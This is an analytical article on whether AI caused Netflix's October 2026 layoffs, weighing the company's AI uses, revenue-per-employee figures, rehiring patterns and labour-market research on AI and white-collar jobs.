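Netflix relied on machine learning long before chatbots. In 2006, when it still rented DVDs by post, it offered $1 million to anyone who could improve its predictions of customers' film ratings by 10%, and paid the prize three years later. In March 2025, its engineers described a newer system. Maintaining a separate model for each kind of recommendation, such as the row of titles to continue watching, had become costly, so they trained one large model on members' viewing histories and let the other systems draw on it. That year Netflix also began testing a search tool that lets members describe in ordinary language what they are in the mood for.

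In advertising, Netflix announced in 2025 that it would use generative AI to blend advertisers' products with the look of its series.

Netflix's best-known use of AI in production is a collapsing building in the Argentine series *The Eternaut*. Sarandos told investors in July 2025 that the team had finished the sequence ten times faster than with conventional visual effects, which would have been too expensive for the series' budget. The makers of *Happy Gilmore 2* used AI to make characters look younger in the opening scene. In March 2026 Netflix bought Ben Affleck's company InterPositive, whose software is trained on a production's own footage and helps editors with tasks such as relighting a shot. Peters told the French programme *Quotidien* that Netflix did not aim to replace actors with AI.

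Netflix has disclosed least about its use of AI in software engineering, the use that bears most directly on the layoffs. The nearest thing to a general statement comes from its October 2025 earnings call. According to a summary in *Netflix Inc (NFLX) 2025 Q3 法說會逐字稿*, from the Taiwanese investment site StatementDog, management said that AI mainly improved internal efficiency and innovation, and that it would assist creative people without replacing them. "Internal efficiency" could mean that engineers finish more work or that the company needs fewer of them.

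Some of these tools let Netflix do the same work with fewer people. Others give subscribers or advertisers something new, which can require more staff, at least while engineers are building it.

| Use | Example | Likely effect on Netflix's own staff |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendations | One large model shared by many features | Mostly a better product, with fewer models to maintain |
| Advertising | Advertisements styled after Netflix series | A new product, with some savings in design work |
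| Film production | The collapsing building in *The Eternaut* | Small, because outside companies do much of the effects work |
| Software engineering | Writing, testing and reviewing code | Could reduce the number of engineers needed |

Most of the AI work Netflix has publicized therefore changes the product, and its film tools have little to do with the departments that lost the most jobs. Affleck's reported quarrel with Lin over InterPositive might help explain why Lin left, but it is not evidence of why 1,000 employees lost their jobs.

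If AI replaced staff, the jobs cut should be ones whose tasks AI can do, output per employee should have risen before the cuts, and Netflix should not be hiring people to do the same work.

### Whether the jobs match what AI can do

The four departments with the greatest cuts (product, technology, legal and human resources) all score high on "AI exposure", economists' term for how much current AI could do or speed up an occupation's tasks. AI agents now often finish programming tasks that would take a skilled engineer a day or more. They can compare a contract with a standard version, summarize it and flag unusual clauses. In human resources, they can answer questions about benefits and screen job applications. IBM's chief executive said in 2025 that AI had taken over the work of a couple of hundred of its human resources employees, while the company hired more programmers and salespeople.

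The match between the departments cut and the jobs exposed to AI is weaker evidence than it seems, because nearly everyone at Netflix works in an office. Marketing, finance and publicity are also exposed, so almost any list of departments would have seemed to fit. High exposure means only that AI could do part of the work. An engineer who writes code twice as fast may still spend most of the week deciding what to build, and a company with many unfinished projects may prefer to keep the engineer and get more done.

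Netflix did have such a list. In February 2026 it was planning live voting and new ways to play games on a television, according to TheWrap's *Netflix Product Team Hit With Layoffs*, which reported a much smaller cut in the same division that month. Most of those jobs were in management and administration, Mediaweek reported. Companies commonly cut such jobs after combining two divisions under one executive, even when AI plays no part.

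The cuts in human resources also have a simple explanation other than AI. Recruiters make up a good part of a human resources department at a growing company, which needs fewer of them once it stops growing. AI explains the cuts least well for the eight film and television executives whom the press named. Software can summarize a script, but much of their work is persuading writers and directors to make things for Netflix.

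This test would be far more useful with job titles than with department names. AI would be a more likely cause if Netflix mostly cut junior programmers, software testers and people who review routine contracts. If it cut managers, recruiters and whole project teams, the layoffs would look like an ordinary reorganization. American layoff notices would give the titles for some of the jobs cut.

### Whether output per employee rose first

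If AI had let Netflix manage with fewer people, output per employee should have risen before October. Outsiders can check this only roughly, by dividing revenue by the number of full-time employees. The Associated Press took the latest headcount from Netflix's regulatory filings, and the company's annual reports give the earlier ones.

| Year | Revenue ($bn) | Full-time employees at year end | Revenue per employee ($m) |
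|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 31.6 | 12,800 | 2.47 |
| 2023 | 33.7 | 13,000 | 2.59 |
| 2024 | 39.0 | 14,000 | 2.79 |
| 2025 | 45.2 | 16,000 | 2.82 |

Revenue per employee rose by 7% in 2024 and by only about 1% in 2025. Netflix rounds its headcount, so the true change in 2025 could have been several points higher or lower, but there is no sign of a jump. The company added a net 2,000 or so employees in 2025, twice as many as it cut in October 2026. Its leaders probably would not have hired that many people if they had believed AI was about to do the work instead.

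They could have changed their minds in 2026, as coding agents improved quickly. In the four quarters to September 2026, Netflix took in $49.7 billion. With a workforce of 16,000 to 17,000, that is $2.9 million to $3.1 million per employee, or 4% to 10% more than in 2025. AI could have contributed to the rise, but price increases alone could also explain it. Netflix credited its growth to memberships, prices and advertising, none of which shows that its engineers or lawyers got more done.

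The layoffs will distort revenue per employee from now on. If a company cuts 6% of its staff and keeps the same revenue, its revenue per employee rises by 6.4%, so Netflix's next annual report can't be used to tell whether AI made staff more productive. A better test would be to compare, using Netflix's engineering records, how long teams took to finish similar software changes before and after they adopted AI tools, and how many faults they had to repair afterwards. For the legal team, the equivalent would be the number of contracts each lawyer completed. Netflix has no obligation to publish the engineering or legal data.

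### Whether Netflix is refilling the posts

No public count compares the posts Netflix cut in October with those it has advertised since.

If Netflix advertises the same jobs again within a few months, AI has not replaced them, and the company probably wanted different or cheaper people. If it leaves the posts empty and its teams keep up the same pace, either AI is doing the work of those who left or the teams had more people than they needed. New jobs for people who build or manage AI systems would suggest that the company is moving money from other work to AI.

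That last pattern would fit Netflix's habits even without a breakthrough in AI, because the approach Lichtenberg traced to Patty McCord includes replacing good people whose skills no longer suit the work. Netflix might replace an engineer who maintained an old system with one who trains models, much as it once replaced employees who knew the DVD business with people who knew streaming. In that case, AI would have changed the skills Netflix wanted but would not have done the departed engineer's work.

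A few advertisements for AI specialists after the cuts would prove little, because Netflix was already advertising such jobs years earlier. In July 2023, while Hollywood's writers and actors were on strike, it sought a manager for its machine-learning platform at a salary of up to $900,000. Comparing AI jobs as a share of all Netflix's advertisements before and after October 2026 would be more useful. Researchers could calculate those shares from archived copies of its careers page, and check whom it hired using the professional profiles of people who joined in 2027.

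### What research on AI and jobs adds

The strongest evidence that AI is reducing employment concerns young workers. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), economists at Stanford, found in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young...* that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. This does not mean that 19% of them were dismissed, because the gap also depends on how employment changed among their peers. For example, if both groups started with 100 jobs, and the comparison group grew to 110 while the exposed group fell to 89, the gap would be about 19% even though the exposed group had lost only 11 jobs.

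The same economists first estimated the gap at 13% in a 2025 paper, *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*. They used monthly records from ADP, the largest payroll company in the United States, to compare workers more and less exposed to AI at the same employer at the same time. If an employer cuts jobs evenly because its sales have slowed, both groups shrink at the same rate and the gap between them doesn't change. That makes AI a more convincing explanation for the gap, though a shock that hit only software jobs, such as over-hiring during the pandemic, could still distort the estimate.

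The finding is hard to apply to Netflix, which probably employs few workers in the age group where the gap appears. For most of its history, the company hired almost no engineers straight from university, preferring to hire experienced people and pay them well.

A report by the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US, covered by Axios in *1m+ missing jobs* (2026), found that the United States had 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than the pre-pandemic trend would predict. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. The remaining 800,000 or so of the shortfall are jobs that the trend predicted but that were never added. The researchers attributed the gap to employers not hiring people, and suggested AI only as a possible cause. Comparing employment with a trend cannot separate the effect of AI from the effects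 of higher interest rates or the 2021 hiring boom.

The evidence from other countries is weaker. The Banque de France reported in *Generative AI* (2026) that permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in occupations exposed to AI since late 2022, but found no discernible fall in total headcount. Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had substantially reduced hiring, according to Head Topics' *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline* (2026). Youth hiring in Canada had also dropped in jobs with little exposure to AI, which points to a general slowdown.

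These researchers see possible effects of AI mostly in hiring. An employer can wait for people to leave and not replace them, which is cheaper than severance and attracts less attention. Netflix instead dismissed 1,000 employees in a day, after a year of heavy recruitment. The research therefore makes AI a slightly less likely explanation for the layoffs than the list of departments alone would suggest.

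Even a perfect study of the labour market could not identify the cause of one company's layoffs, because it would estimate an average over thousands of employers. If AI caused a tenth of all layoffs in exposed occupations, Netflix's could belong to that tenth or to the other nine-tenths. Determining whether AI caused them would require knowing whether Netflix would have cut the same jobs without current AI tools. Slow growth gave its leaders a reason to cut jobs either way. Other studios were also reducing staff. According to mxdwn Movies, Disney cut 300 jobs in its latest round, and Paramount, which had a merger to absorb, cut 2,000.

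### Companies that credit AI and companies that do not mention it

Employers blamed AI for about 55,000 of the 1.2 million job cuts they announced in the United States in 2025, according to the outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas. That is less than 5%, but the figure depends on the reasons companies were willing to give, so the true share could be higher or lower.

Some companies have good reason to exaggerate AI's role in job cuts, because crediting AI makes an executive look ahead of competitors, while admitting to hiring too many people means confessing a mistake. When Jack Dorsey's payments company Block cut nearly half its staff in February 2026 and cited AI, its shares rose sharply. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, predicted in June 2025 that AI would shrink the company's office workforce. When Amazon cut 14,000 office jobs that October, many people attributed the cuts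 to AI, but Jassy then said that AI was not really the reason and cited culture and too many layers of management.

A company can also make a claim about AI sincerely but too early. The Swedish payments company Klarna announced in 2024 that its AI assistant was doing the work of 700 customer service agents. The following year it began recruiting people for customer service again because quality had suffered.

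Netflix has stronger reasons than most companies to keep quiet about any role AI played in its job cuts. It depends on writers and actors who went on strike in 2023 partly over AI, and they would have quickly seen a headline about AI replacing 1,000 people. A memo that blamed AI would also have alarmed the engineers Netflix wanted to keep. The co-CEOs' silence about AI in front of staff is therefore weak evidence that it played no part.

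Their apparent silence in front of investors deserves more weight. Netflix had promoted AI's effect on efficiency a year earlier, and in October 2026 it needed good news about margins after lowering its advertising forecast. Investors would have welcomed AI savings as an explanation for the cuts. Either Netflix had no such savings worth mentioning, or it thought the trouble in Hollywood would hurt it more than investors' approval would help.

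AI could also have affected the layoffs without being anyone's reason for them. Goldberg reported that Netflix told department heads to identify expendable employees. The heads of engineering and legal, for example, might well have chosen people whose work the remaining staff could now handle with AI tools. The co-CEOs could then truthfully say that they had cut jobs to focus the company's spending, even though AI had influenced who lost their jobs. Only the department heads' lists, and their notes on why each job could go, would show how often that happened.
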